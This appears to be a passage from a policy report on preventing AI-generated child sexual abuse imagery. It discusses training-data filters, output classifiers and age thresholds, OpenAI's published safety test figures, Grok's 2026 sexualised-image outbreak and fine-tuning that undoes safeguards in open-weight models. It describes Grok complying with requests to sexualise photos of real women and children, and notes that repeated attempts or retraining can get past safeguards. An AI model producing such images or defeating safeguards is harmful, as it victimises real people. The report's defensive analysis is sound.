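Creţu and colleagues also tested the filter alone, whereas a hosted service can add other safeguards. If a filter reduces the chance of success to 0.2 and a separate check on the finished pictures blocks nine out of ten successes, the chance falls to 0.02 and the number of attempts needed rises from 14 to 149. Each attempt also gives the provider a chance to notice what the user is doing. A filter that looks almost useless by itself could therefore be a reasonable part of a larger system, provided that the pictures that get past the filter are not the same ones the check misses.

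Showing that a model is safe is much harder than showing that it isn't. Creţu and colleagues suggest that a developer might aim to make a task take 20 years. At ten seconds per attempt, that is about 63 million attempts, so the success rate must be below one in 21 million. To be 95 per cent confident of a rate that low, testers would need to make about 63 million attempts without a single success.

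### Keeping children and sexual content apart

Developers can keep images of children in the training data for general-purpose models if they remove sexual content from it. Only models for adult material would then need to exclude children. No model would be trained on both children and sexual content, which it could combine to produce abuse imagery.

For a general-purpose model, removing sexual images from the training data seems clearly better than removing images of children. Most users need pictures of children more often than sexual ones, and filtering out sexual content discards less data. LAION's stricter version lost about 3 per cent of its entries, while the child filter removed 27 per cent of the pictures in Creţu and colleagues' datasets. The two figures come from different collections and filters of different strictness, but the gap is large. A model trained without sexual content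 would also be less useful for making fake nudes of adults.

Creţu and colleagues chose to remove images of children because "under 18" is a clearer boundary than "sexually explicit". Medical pictures, classical paintings and beach photographs make sexual content hard to define, and a filter with a vague target is hard to test. They also note that developers trained one generation of models without the pictures that a classifier rated as most sexual, and that other researchers found those models could still produce sexual content. As with partial filtering of children, enough of the targeted images remained in the training data for the models to learn from them.

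The adult model would be the more dangerous of the two. It would be trained extensively on sexual imagery, so its safety would depend on the kind of child detector that missed at least 6 per cent of children in the tests. A developer could reduce the risk by building the training set from pictures of performers with documented ages instead of filtering pictures from the web, although this would make the set smaller and more expensive. If either model were open-weight, users could also try to undo the exclusion by fine-tuning.

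Researchers could compare the two approaches without using illegal material. Creţu and colleagues removed images of children and kept images of glasses. Researchers could repeat the experiment with a filter that removes images of glasses instead, to see whether the number of attempts rises above 12.

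## Checks on requests and outputs in hosted services

Developers filter training data before anyone uses a model, but the provider of a hosted model can also check every request and finished picture during use, because both pass through its servers. It can also notice when one account repeatedly tries to make forbidden images. How much these checks prevent depends on what the provider forbids and how well its software can judge age. OpenAI has published detailed test results for its image and video services, but they include no catch rate for sexual images of children.

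### From request to report

Suppose someone uploads a photograph to a well-defended service and types an instruction to change it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes most of the checks this request would face. (A system card is a document in which a developer sets out a model's risks and safety tests.)

The service first checks the text. A language model compares the instruction with the provider's rules and can refuse it before the image generator runs. This stops people who say plainly what they want. But the text check can't assess the picture that would result, and an instruction that is harmless for one photograph may be abusive for another.

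The service also checks uploads with hash matching, which finds copies of known CSAM. A match is strong evidence because analysts have already looked at the original. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the company rejects a confirmed match, reports it to NCMEC and bans the account.

Hash matching cannot identify a newly generated picture, because no hotline has seen it yet. Once a hotline has confirmed a synthetic image, other services can use hash matching to block copies of it.

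For pictures that are not on any list, providers use classifiers, models trained to sort images into categories. One detects signs of abuse, while another estimates whether a photograph shows a child. Neither would indicate a problem with an ordinary school portrait, so the service has to consider the photograph and the instruction together. When OpenAI launched its GPT-4o image generator in March 2025, it avoided that judgement by refusing all edits to realistic pictures of children. The rule also stopped parents from retouching family photographs, but it did not rely on software to identify sexual content.

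If the request passes, the model generates a picture, and an output classifier examines it before the user sees it. This check can catch a forbidden picture that came from an innocent request, but it can't identify the person shown or determine whether they exist. For video, OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes software that scans frames, scene descriptions and transcripts of the sound.

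Human reviewers can consider things that a classifier handles badly, such as a series of requests that look worse together than separately. But they can review only a tiny share of what a large service produces, and they will rarely find what the software missed if they mostly see what it flagged.

The provider can then close the account and report the user. Thorn wants these reports to state whether the material is AI-generated, altered or unaltered, and to include the prompt and the model where the company has them. Such a report is much more useful to the police than one that contains only a file. The provider can't see what happens to a picture after the user downloads it. OpenAI adds an invisible watermark and a record of origin to each image, which could help investigators tell synthetic files from recordings. Thorn warns, however, that people can easily remove simple metadata.

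### Combining age with sexual content

Most sexual pictures of adults are legal, and so are most pictures of children. An output classifier therefore has to combine two estimates. In a simple version, *p* is the estimated chance that the person is under 18, *s* is the estimated chance that the picture is sexual, and the service blocks the picture if

p × s ≥ t

where *t* is a threshold that the provider chooses. A toddler on a beach might score p = 0.99 and s = 0.1, which gives about 0.1. A sexual picture of someone who could be 17 or 21 might score p = 0.4 and s = 0.9, which gives 0.36. A threshold of 0.2 would block only the second picture, while a threshold of 0.5 would let both through. (The product is a true probability only if the two estimates are independent, which they may not be.)

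A provider can also tighten its limits on sexual content when a request appears to involve a minor. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) reports that the company applied much stricter limits in its first public video generator once software classified a request as involving someone under 18.

Errors in age estimates matter most near 18. Software that is wrong by three years will still classify a 6-year-old as a child, but it can classify a 17-year-old as an adult. The table shows a hypothetical age estimator whose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years.

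| True age | Treated as a child if the cut-off is 18 | Treated as a child if the cut-off is 22 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 17 | 63% | 95% |
| 20 | 25% | 75% |
| 25 | 1% | 16% |

Raising the cut-off to 22 protects most 17-year-olds, but it also treats three-quarters of 20-year-olds as children. This matters little to a service that bans all sexual content. A service that permits adult nudity would block many legal pictures, so it has a commercial reason to keep the cut-off low.

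Age is harder to judge in generated people because they have no date of birth. A tester who labels a synthetic face as 17 is giving an opinion, and another tester may disagree. Drawings are harder still, because artists often give adult characters large eyes, small noses and other features that software has learned to associate with children. The classifier may also have to detect whether a picture is a drawing, since different rules can apply to drawings.

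OpenAI tested Sora's age classifier on almost 5,000 pictures in 2024. It was supposed to flag realistic children and leave everyone else alone.

| Picture | Number tested | Flagged as a realistic child |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic child | 1,589 | 1,555 (97.9%) |
| Realistic adult | 1,370 | 36 (2.6%) |
| Drawn or otherwise fictitious child | 1,050 | 323 (30.8%) |
| Drawn or otherwise fictitious adult | 965 | 7 (0.7%) |

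This is much better than the best detector in the study by Creţu and colleagues, though the test pictures were different. Most of the false flags were drawings of children that the software misclassified as realistic. Under OpenAI's rules, these errors mainly inconvenienced people making harmless cartoons.

The classifier missed 34 realistic children, or 2.1 per cent, but OpenAI gives no breakdown by age. If 100 of the children were 16 or 17 and accounted for all 34 misses, the classifier would have missed about a third of the older teenagers. OpenAI also acknowledges that age estimators may systematically underestimate the age of people from some racial groups. Adults from those groups would then have more of their pictures blocked.

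For GPT-4o, OpenAI built a new classifier on top of this one and set it to treat borderline cases as children. It caught 97 per cent of 1,113 realistic children, but a fifth of the pictures it labelled as children were something else. The published figures imply that it mistook about one in five realistic adults for children, compared with one in 38 in the Sora test. The new classifier caught no larger a share of the children than the earlier one did, so the pictures in the GPT-4o test were probably harder to classify.

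### Why most flags can be wrong

A detector can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it flags something. Suppose a service makes 10 million images a day, of which 100 are illegal. Its classifier catches 99 per cent of the illegal images and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest:

- correct flags: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- false flags: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

About 1 per cent of the flagged pictures are illegal, because harmless pictures outnumber illegal ones by 100,000 to 1. If each flag takes one minute to review, checking them all requires 168 hours of work a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts.

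With a stricter threshold, the classifier might catch 90 per cent of illegal images and wrongly flag 0.01 per cent of the rest. Each day it would produce 90 correct flags and 1,000 false ones, which three reviewers could handle, but it would miss ten illegal images instead of one.

The provider can set different thresholds for blocking and reporting. Blocking 10,000 harmless pictures out of 10 million is a minor drawback if it also stops 99 illegal ones, and most users would try again. But as with Amazon's training-data scans, the blocking threshold would be too loose for reporting, and here each false report could put an innocent user under suspicion. The provider should therefore report only what a person has confirmed.

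Reviewers can also use account records to separate offenders from users flagged by mistake. Suppose a million ordinary users make ten pictures each, and five others make all 100 illegal images, 20 each. If false flags fall at random, nearly 10,000 ordinary users get at least one flag, but only about 45 get two or more. All five offenders almost certainly get many. A reviewer who looked only at accounts with repeated flags would have about 50 to check.

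False flags aren't entirely random, because someone who often makes pictures of young-looking adults will collect more of them. Repeated flags also won't identify a teenager who makes a single image of a classmate. The output classifier can still block that image, but if it misses the image, the account history is of little help.

### What OpenAI's tests measured

The table shows the most closely related results from four OpenAI tests. Where a cell has two figures, they refer to two versions of the test or the model.

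| Service | What OpenAI tested | Success at preventing unsafe results | Harmless material wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o images, March 2025 | Erotic content, human-written test cases | 97.9% | 11.6% |
| Sora 2 video, September 2025 | Adult sexual content, without and with a real person's likeness | 96.0% and 98.4% | 3.8% and 2.4% |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0, April 2026 | Forbidden images of all kinds, in standard and "thinking" mode | 96.1% and 87.5% | Not given |
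| ChatGPT Images 2.5, September 2026 | Requests meant to produce forbidden sexual images, two models | 99.5% and 99.0% | Not given |

The rows are not all directly comparable. The GPT-4o and Images 2.5 rows count every test request that did not end with a forbidden picture reaching the user, including requests the model answered with something harmless. The Sora 2 and Images 2.0 rows count only unsafe material that the checks had to stop.

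OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a test using 3,112 requests designed to produce forbidden images. An automated grader judged that 685 of the resulting pictures broke the rules. The text check would have caught 529 of these, the image check 598, and the two together 658, leaving 27. If the two checks had missed pictures independently of each other, about 20 would have escaped both. So some pictures were hard for both checks, but the overlap was modest, and the image check would have caught 129 pictures that the text check missed.

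In thinking mode, where the model reasons about a request before generating an image, the same checks caught only 87.5 per cent of forbidden images, a much smaller share than in standard mode. But the model also made far fewer forbidden images, because it turned many bad requests into harmless pictures. As a result, a forbidden image got through in about 0.8 per cent of attempts, against 0.9 per cent in standard mode. The checks probably caught a smaller share because the model had already prevented the obvious cases, and those that remained were more difficult.

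The Images 2.5 figures for sexual content are encouraging but imprecise. One model let through 0.52 per cent and the other 1.04 per cent, compared with 2.07 per cent for Images 2.0. These percentages are consistent with one, two and four pictures in a test of 193 requests. With one failure in 193, the true rate could be almost 3 per cent. OpenAI notes that none of the differences in what got through is statistically significant.

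If the 0.52 per cent success rate is accurate, a user would need about 580 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of success, by the repeated-attempts formula. The service would have blocked about 500 of them, which gives the provider plenty of warning. Real users could need far fewer attempts, because they learn from refusals and the test used a fixed list of requests.

OpenAI's March 2025 results also show that adding safeguards can increase wrongful refusals. With only the checks on prompts and outputs running, 95.5 per cent of the outside testers' cases, across all topics, ended without a forbidden result, and the checks wrongly refused 5.9 per cent of permitted requests. When OpenAI added refusals by the chat model, the share of cases without a forbidden result rose to 97.1 per cent and wrongful refusals rose to 14.4 per cent. On requests chosen to resemble ordinary use, wrongful refusals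 stayed below 1 per cent.

None of the four system cards reports how often the service stopped sexual images of minors. Those for Images 2.0 and 2.5 mention several evaluations for high-risk categories involving minors but give no results, and the one for Sora 2 describes child-safety checks without giving a catch rate. The rates might be better than those for adult content, because OpenAI applies extra classifiers and stricter thresholds. They could also be worse for older teenagers, whom software easily misclassifies as adults. Legal obstacles to a public test do not explain why the cards omit the number of accounts closed for child-safety violations or the share of flags that reviewers confirmed.

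Coverage has gaps too. According to the Sora 2 card, OpenAI scanned business customers' inputs and outputs unless they met strict criteria for an exemption, and it did not say how many did. (OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) now carries a notice that the Sora product closed in April 2026.)

Totals for the wider industry are even less informative about catch rates. Thorn's *Annual Progress Report* (2025) covers eight companies reporting for the first time, among them Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as several that had already been reporting. Thorn says that participating companies blocked hundreds of thousands of attempts to generate harmful content, a figure it took from the companies and did not verify. A service could report a large number of blocked attempts because its checks are excellent, or because it has poor checks and a great many abusive users. Distinguishing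 the two would require knowing how many attempts succeeded.

### Grok's image editing in early 2026

The best-documented failure of a hosted service involved Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. In December 2025, X began letting users edit pictures that other people had posted by using Grok with one click. Users could also request edits from Grok's public account, which posted the results for anyone to see. Many asked it to sexualise photographs of real women and children, and it often complied.

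Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. They ran 525,000 of them through one model to detect women and another to detect sexual content, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41 per cent of the total, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

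*Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2026) is the source of the widely quoted estimate that Grok produced about 23,000 sexualised images of children in 11 days. The campaign group took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok produced in that period. It classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, and 101 of these appeared to show children. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 for the total.

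The group's figure covers "sexualized" images, which by its definition included people in swimwear or underwear. It is not a count of CSAM, although *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes it as one. The group's researchers took steps to avoid viewing CSAM. Some of the images were probably illegal, but the sample can't show how many. The group also did not see the prompts or the original photographs, so it does not know how many images were edits of real children.

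The figure may also be too low. Reviewers counted only people who were clearly under 18, which would exclude many older teenagers. They also relied on software to help find the children, and the sample contained only images posted on X. A study by AI Forensics, described by Computer Weekly, used 50,000 posts mentioning Grok and found people in "minimal attire" in 53 per cent of the images. It used a different definition and covered slightly earlier dates, but it supports the view that sexualised images made up a large share of the output.

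The base rate was also much higher in the group's sample, where about one image in 200 was a sexualised picture of a child, compared with one illegal image in 100,000 in the invented example. If the same hypothetical detector had looked for the images the group counted, it would have flagged about 23,100 of them correctly and 4,600 other images by mistake, so more than four in five flags would have been right. A provider facing an outbreak like this could act on automatic flags with much more confidence than usual.

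X let people alter strangers' photographs in sexualised ways until the middle of January, so its failure was not a matter of a good classifier missing a few difficult cases. No detector helps much if the rules permit what it detects. Staffing may also have been a problem. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. She also found that X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual risk reports under EU law, and that in one of them it called the spread of CSAM a "low risk item".

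X restricted the feature to paying users on 8 or 9 January, and the number of images fell sharply. On 14 January, X said that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also said it would block such requests in countries where the images are illegal, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. Conger and colleagues reported a week later that the limits did not apply to Grok's own app and website.

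Removing existing images took longer. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reports that 29 of the 101 sampled images of children were still public on 15 January. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that still found sexualised deepfakes on the service. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok was still making some sexualised images without the subjects' consent.

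Ofcom, the British regulator, opened its investigation into X within two weeks of the outbreak. It could fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and its handling of reports and complaints. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, contains no findings on whether X broke its duties on illegal content.

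The case also exposed a gap in British law, which can let a regulator investigate the network where the images appeared but not the company that built the generator. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, Ofcom decided in February that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction in this investigation. The Online Safety Act covers what people encounter on X, but Ofcom acknowledged that its reach over AI chatbots is limited.

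The European Commission's investigation was also unresolved in early December 2026, when the EU's new ban on AI nudification tools took effect. Vergnolle doubts that more rules will help if the Commission does not enforce the existing ones. Her doubt seems fair, since X already had a legal duty to assess such risks and did not do so for Grok.

The American states of Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies under consumer law on 23 November (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users to a lagging product. The AI company, now called SpaceXSI, replied that it promptly tightened protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it takes action against accounts and notifies the police. Private plaintiffs are also suing, alleging that Grok made nude images from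 photographs taken of them as children (Hutchinson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*).

Outsiders could measure this episode because Grok posted its images publicly. When a service returns images only to the person who requested them, nobody outside the company can sample them. The lack of similar figures for other services is therefore weak evidence that their checks work better.

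### Whether logging deters users

A hosted service can link a request to an account, and often to a payment card and an internet address. That gives people who want illegal images a good reason to avoid it. Some may give up, while others may move to software that nobody monitors. The provider would see only that the attempts had stopped, not which of these had happened.

The number of Grok images fell after X began charging. This could be entirely because people who didn't pay lost access, so the drop doesn't establish that payment deterred users by making them easier to identify. Thorn reports that companies showed users millions of warning and prevention messages after forbidden requests, but it doesn't say what those users did next.

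The IWF found 202 custom models on a dark-web forum, which is consistent with the idea that some offenders prefer tools without a provider. But this finding doesn't show that they chose those tools to avoid logging. They may have wanted pictures that hosted services block, or likenesses of particular children that a general model had never learned.

Which users leave a hosted service matters more than how many leave. A curious teenager who is refused and warned may never try again, and in that case the check has protected a classmate. Someone with a strong and lasting interest in this material has more reason to learn to run a model at home. Monitoring would then work best on the people who were easiest to stop, and leave a smaller but more committed group using tools that keep no central record.

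Providers could test part of this without exposing any child to extra risk. They would block every forbidden request as usual, but randomly show some users a plain refusal and others a refusal with a warning that the provider logs and reports attempts. If fewer people in the second group tried again, the warning would have deterred them from using that service. To find out whether they had gone elsewhere, researchers would need to survey users or look at devices that police had seized.

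Hosted services can still detect someone who has moved to a private model. Steven Anderegg allegedly made his images on his own laptop, but the case against him began with a report from Meta about his Instagram messages.

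## What can be done about open-weight models and fine-tuning

The provider of a hosted model can check requests and images only because they pass through its servers. A developer who releases a model's weights gives up that control. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without its filters, retrain it to produce what the developer tried to exclude, and share copies. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. A developer can at best make harmful retraining too much trouble for most people.

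Releasing a model's weights is also permanent. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, but outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so the company restored the old one. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that withdrawing a download can still slow a harmful model's spread, but existing copies keep working. Misuse of open-weight models is also harder to trace, according to a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026 by IISD, a sustainable-development institute.

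### How many custom models there are

Nobody has a full count of the models people have made to generate AI-CSAM. Kale and colleagues say that most AI-generated abuse material now comes from open-weight models, but they give no figure. The IWF found 202 custom models in December 2025, all on one forum. It thinks the true number is much larger, because people also share models in closed groups and over encrypted networks that its analysts can't see.

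IWF analysts have also seen some dark-web communities warn members not to use hosted services because a provider could trace them. These warnings are better evidence than the forum count for the claim that logging drives some committed offenders to open-weight models.

The largest public count covers models that generate likenesses of real people, mostly celebrities. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found 34,439 such models on one hosting site, with 14.9 million downloads by the end of 2024. At least one depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of the roughly 2,000 deepfake models they examined more closely on two sites, 96 per cent depicted women.

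These are not counts of AI-CSAM models. Hawkins and colleagues found none designed to produce realistic pictures of minors, although they relied on names, tags and descriptions, which an uploader can falsify. The download figure shows that many people want models of particular individuals, but not how many went on to make sexual imagery, because the researchers generated no pictures.

### Filtering training data before release

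Users can't simply switch off a training-data filter, because it changes what the model has learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether the filter's effect survives retraining in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several text models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter used a keyword list and removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training data.

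The filtered models contained much less knowledge of the excluded topics and performed about as well as the unfiltered models on other topics. They also withstood more than ten times as much retraining on the excluded topics as models with the best defences added after training. This is impressive because most earlier defences for open-weight models had failed quickly.

The filtering results may not carry over to images. O'Brien and colleagues studied only text models and one subject. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. Results vary even for technical knowledge, and Casper and colleagues cite a test in which a filter applied to gpt-oss was ineffective. The visual information an image generator needs to produce AI-CSAM is not rare, since pictures of children and pictures of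 sexual activity are both common.

The obstacle to retraining is also different. O'Brien and colleagues think that someone trying to restore the biology knowledge filtered out of a model would struggle most to find good training data, which experts have to write. People who collect CSAM already have images, so the need for training data would do little to stop the most committed offenders, though it might stop a teenager who has none. Creţu and colleagues found that fine-tuning restored nearly all of what their image filter had removed, but they had filtered out images of children rather than sexual content.

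Three generations of one company's image generator provide some evidence on filtering sexual content. The company removed adult content from the middle generation's training data, then apparently stopped doing so after users complained. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) counts the custom variants of each generation on a hosting site. The table adds the approximate number of other variants, calculated from the paper's ratios.

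| Generation | Variants tagged as adult | Other variants | Adult variants per 100 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 37,075 | about 76,000 | 49 |
| Filtered | 186 | about 900 | 20 |
| After filtering apparently stopped | 19,015 | about 28,000 | 69 |

The number of adult variants fell by more than 99 per cent, but the number of other variants fell by almost as much, so most of the drop reflects how few people customised the filtered generation for any purpose. Relative to other uses, adult use fell by more than half, which is still a useful reduction. Kamachee and colleagues call the drop in adult variants a notable success for filtering, though they acknowledge that changes in the model's design or in users' tastes may also have contributed.

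Users may have abandoned the filtered generation partly because it was bad at adult content. If so, the filter worked, but it also gave the company a commercial reason to stop filtering. These figures all concern adult content, so they are only indirect evidence of how filtering affects AI-CSAM.

### Training a model to resist retraining

Developers can also try to make a finished model hard to retrain on forbidden subjects. In *GIFT*, Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) alternated training that damaged an image model's internal representation of a forbidden subject with training that preserved its ability to depict permitted ones. They tested the method on objects, painting styles and pornography. It became much harder to restore the forbidden subject through later retraining, while ordinary pictures stayed close to their original quality.

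The protection was partial. In a test with Van Gogh's style, the retrained model eventually produced pictures much like the examples used to retrain it, but it couldn't apply the style to a new subject such as a cat. A similar result for AI-CSAM would be useful, because a model that only imitates files its user already has would be much less harmful than one that can put a known victim in new scenes.

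Developers can't rely on such methods yet. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, tested four of them and found that they protected models much less when the retraining differed from what the developer had planned for. GIFT, which they did not test, would need to pass the same kind of test before anyone treated it as more than an obstacle.

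These methods also often need examples of the forbidden material, Kale and colleagues point out, and developers generally can't train on CSAM. A method that blocked a model from learning about children and sexual content together, while leaving users free to train it on either alone, might avoid this problem. Kale and colleagues say researchers have barely explored the idea.

### Tests after retraining and what developers disclose

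The UK AI Security Institute rates full-access audits and training data filtering as the two most important measures for open-weight models. In a full-access audit, testers can change the model as well as send it requests, so they can measure what it does after a deliberate attempt to remove its safeguards, which an ordinary test would miss.

Nearly all image generators can probably be retrained to produce sexual content, so it is more useful to compare a new model with those people can already download than to ask whether such retraining is possible. Releasing a model that is no more realistic and no easier to retrain than those adds little risk, but if the new model is much better at video, the developer has a reason to delay.

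There is little sign that developers do this. Kamachee and colleagues looked for safeguards in the licences and developers' technical reports (dated 2023 to 2025) for ten video model families that were popular in October 2025.

| Safeguard against sexual misuse | Model families out of ten |
|---|---|
| Filtering sexual content from training data | 2 |
| Further training to suppress sexual content or resist retraining | 0 |
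| Testing whether the model produces sexual content | 2 |
| Testing after fine-tuning | 0 |
| Staged release | 0 |
| Licence terms against non-consensual sexual imagery | 5 |

The table shows only what developers disclosed, so their actual practice could be better. The researchers read only English-language reports, and some of the developers work mainly in other languages. They also wrote to the developers and got one brief reply, which is the source of one filtering entry and one testing entry. Still, the most common safeguard was a licence term, which a developer can hardly enforce against someone running the model at home.

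Disclosure matters because without it outsiders can't work out why a safeguard failed. The other developer that reported filtering described it in one sentence, and people still made a lot of adult content with the model. The filter may have been weak, or users may have undone its effect by retraining the model.

A law Arkansas passed in April 2025 gives developers a reason to do more. It lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator that someone has used to make deepfakes, if the developer had no reasonable safeguards. Courts would have to decide whether a filter is reasonable when users can undo its effect. If they required unbreakable safeguards, no open-weight developer could comply, and the law would give developers no reason to adopt imperfect ones.

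### Staged and withheld release

In a staged release, a developer can first offer a new model as a hosted service, watch how people misuse it, and then decide whether to release the weights. This gives the developer some evidence before making a decision that can't be reversed. The trial would probably reveal curious and careless users but few committed offenders, who have good reason to wait for a version that nobody monitors. Finding little misuse would therefore be weak evidence that release is safe. Kamachee and colleagues add that staged release is harder for small developers and universities than for large companies, because someone has to run and monitor the service.

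If a developer keeps a model's weights private, people can't retrain it on their own computers unless someone steals the weights. How much abuse this prevents depends on whether another developer releases a similar model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds that developers and governments have no common standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly, and proposes tiers of openness based on rigorous risk assessment.

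Such tiers would need to account for what a model produces. If they depended only on a model's general capability, an image generator could qualify for full release because it can't write software or plan an attack, even though it poses a serious risk to children.

### Hosting sites and shared fingerprints

People usually find openly shared custom models through hosting sites. In Partnership on AI's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, Thorn recommends that developers and hosts remove models that are trained on CSAM or capable of creating it. Removing models trained on CSAM is clearly right, but "capable" is harder to apply because it could cover almost any image generator that someone might retrain. Hosts could instead judge a model by what it was made for, which is the test in the proposed British offence.

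Removal could be fairly efficient because a small group does most of the uploading. Hawkins and colleagues counted 2,804 accounts that had uploaded celebrity models. Half of them had uploaded only one model each, while the rest had uploaded 96 per cent of the total, including 975 from a single account. Closing the busiest accounts would have a large effect, at least until their owners opened new ones.

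The same site reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for AI-CSAM and was removing another five to ten a month. Hawkins and colleagues take this as a sign that active enforcement works. It probably does to some extent, but the figures don't show how many such models the site missed.

In May 2025, the site banned models that recreate real people. According to Kamachee and colleagues, users then saved more than 5,000 of these models and uploaded them to another host, where some stayed available for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests. This is good evidence that bans need to cover several hosts at once. But 5,000 is about one in seven of the models counted at the end of 2024, and the total had probably grown by May. Most of the banned models seem not to have reappeared in that collection, though people who had already downloaded them could keep using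 them.

Hosts can also share fingerprints of known illegal model files, as they do for known CSAM, and block matching uploads. Kale and colleagues warn that current lists match only exact copies, so they miss files with even minor changes. They want researchers to develop fingerprints that still match a slightly altered model, as perceptual fingerprints do for pictures. Compiling a list is also difficult, because someone may have to collect the files from sites dedicated to child abuse, at some legal and psychological risk. The UK AI Security Institute suggests marking the weights themselves so that investigators can trace a model's origin. People can remove such marks, but many won't make the effort.

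### Payment companies and app stores

The May 2025 ban followed new regulations and pressure from payment processors. Payment processors have this influence because large hosting sites need revenue. They could put similar pressure on nudify apps, whose operators depend on payments, advertising and app store listings.

Apps are an especially promising target because many of their users could not or would not run a model themselves. An app store can stop new installations of an app even if the underlying model's weights can't be recalled. Kale and colleagues say that few companies try to keep such services out of search results and listings, and they urge regulators to examine what app stores and search engines do. They also note that Meta has removed advertisements for nudify apps.

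None of this affects someone who shares models for free on a dark-web forum. Payment companies can also overreach. A site that fears losing card payments may remove legal adult content because banning it is easier than reviewing it. Clear rules about real people's likenesses and about children would reduce that risk.

### The dispute over open release

Releasing model weights openly helps research, including safety research. Abdalla and colleagues and Li and colleagues could test resistance to retraining only because they could change the models' weights. The UK AI Security Institute also credits open-weight models with allowing wider testing and making the market less concentrated in a few companies. Open-weight models can also protect privacy, since people can edit family photographs at home without sending them to a company. That benefit is hard to separate from the danger, because the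 same privacy protects people making AI-CSAM.

An article in Tech Policy Press argues that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels whether or not they release the weights. The effect of applying the same rule to open and closed models depends on what the law requires. Open release could continue if developers had to assess risks and filter training data. But if they had to match the protection of a good hosted service, few could release a capable image generator openly, because they can't monitor how people use a released model or fix the copies people have downloaded.

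Kamachee and colleagues accept that open-weight models are valuable and will probably remain available, and argue for reducing the harm without banning them. This seems the most defensible position for image generators. Research, competition and privacy rarely depend on a model's ability to make sexual pictures, so a developer could filter out sexual content and keep most of the benefits of openness. The filtering would mainly affect adults who want to make legal sexual imagery at home. They have a real interest in doing so, but a separate model for adult material could serve it.

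### What new safeguards achieve while old models circulate

Safeguards on new models can stop some people from making AI-CSAM even though older models remain available. The common objection that such safeguards are pointless assumes that everyone who wants AI-CSAM already has an older model or would look for one. Suppose that 1,000 people would misuse a new video model if it had no safeguards. Of these, 600 already have an older model, 250 would find one if the safeguards blocked them, and 150 would give up. The safeguards would then prevent those 150 people from making AI-CSAM, while the other 85 per cent would still be able to make it with older models.

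Those numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Kamachee and colleagues think many people would give up, because a substantial share of offenders are teenagers with little technical skill. They also cite research on film and music piracy, in which removing pirate links from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent, even though determined users could still find free copies. The comparison is imperfect because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, while AI-CSAM has no lawful equivalent in many countries. A teenager who acts on impulse may still give up if easy-to-use tools are unavailable, and since one pupil can target a whole class, deterring that pupil could protect many children.

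The other 850 people in the example would be left with the older model. How much that matters depends on how much better the new one is. Older generators can already produce still pictures that pass for photographs, so safeguards on a slightly better one would deny these people little. In 2025, by contrast, several open-weight video models came out and realistic video became a regular part of the IWF's work. Older image models were a poor substitute for anyone who wanted video, so safeguards on the first capable video models could have prevented much more than the same safeguards will on later ones. They would have had to be in place at release, because a developer can't add them to copies that people have already downloaded.

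## Testing safeguards when the test output would be illegal

The usual way to test a safeguard is to try to defeat it, which AI companies call red teaming. Staff or outside experts send a model requests it should refuse, and the developer fixes the failures they find. With AI-CSAM, a successful attempt would produce an illegal image. Kale and colleagues report that some developers therefore test harmless stand-ins, while others avoid such testing altogether. They list 15 open problems in preventing AI-CSAM, and legal limits on evaluation affect ten of them.

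Testers acting in good faith still face legal risk. In Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the British minister Lord Hanson says that testers could face prosecution if they create illegal images during a test. The risk is greatest with badly protected models, because they are the most likely to produce such images.

### Who may hold or make the material

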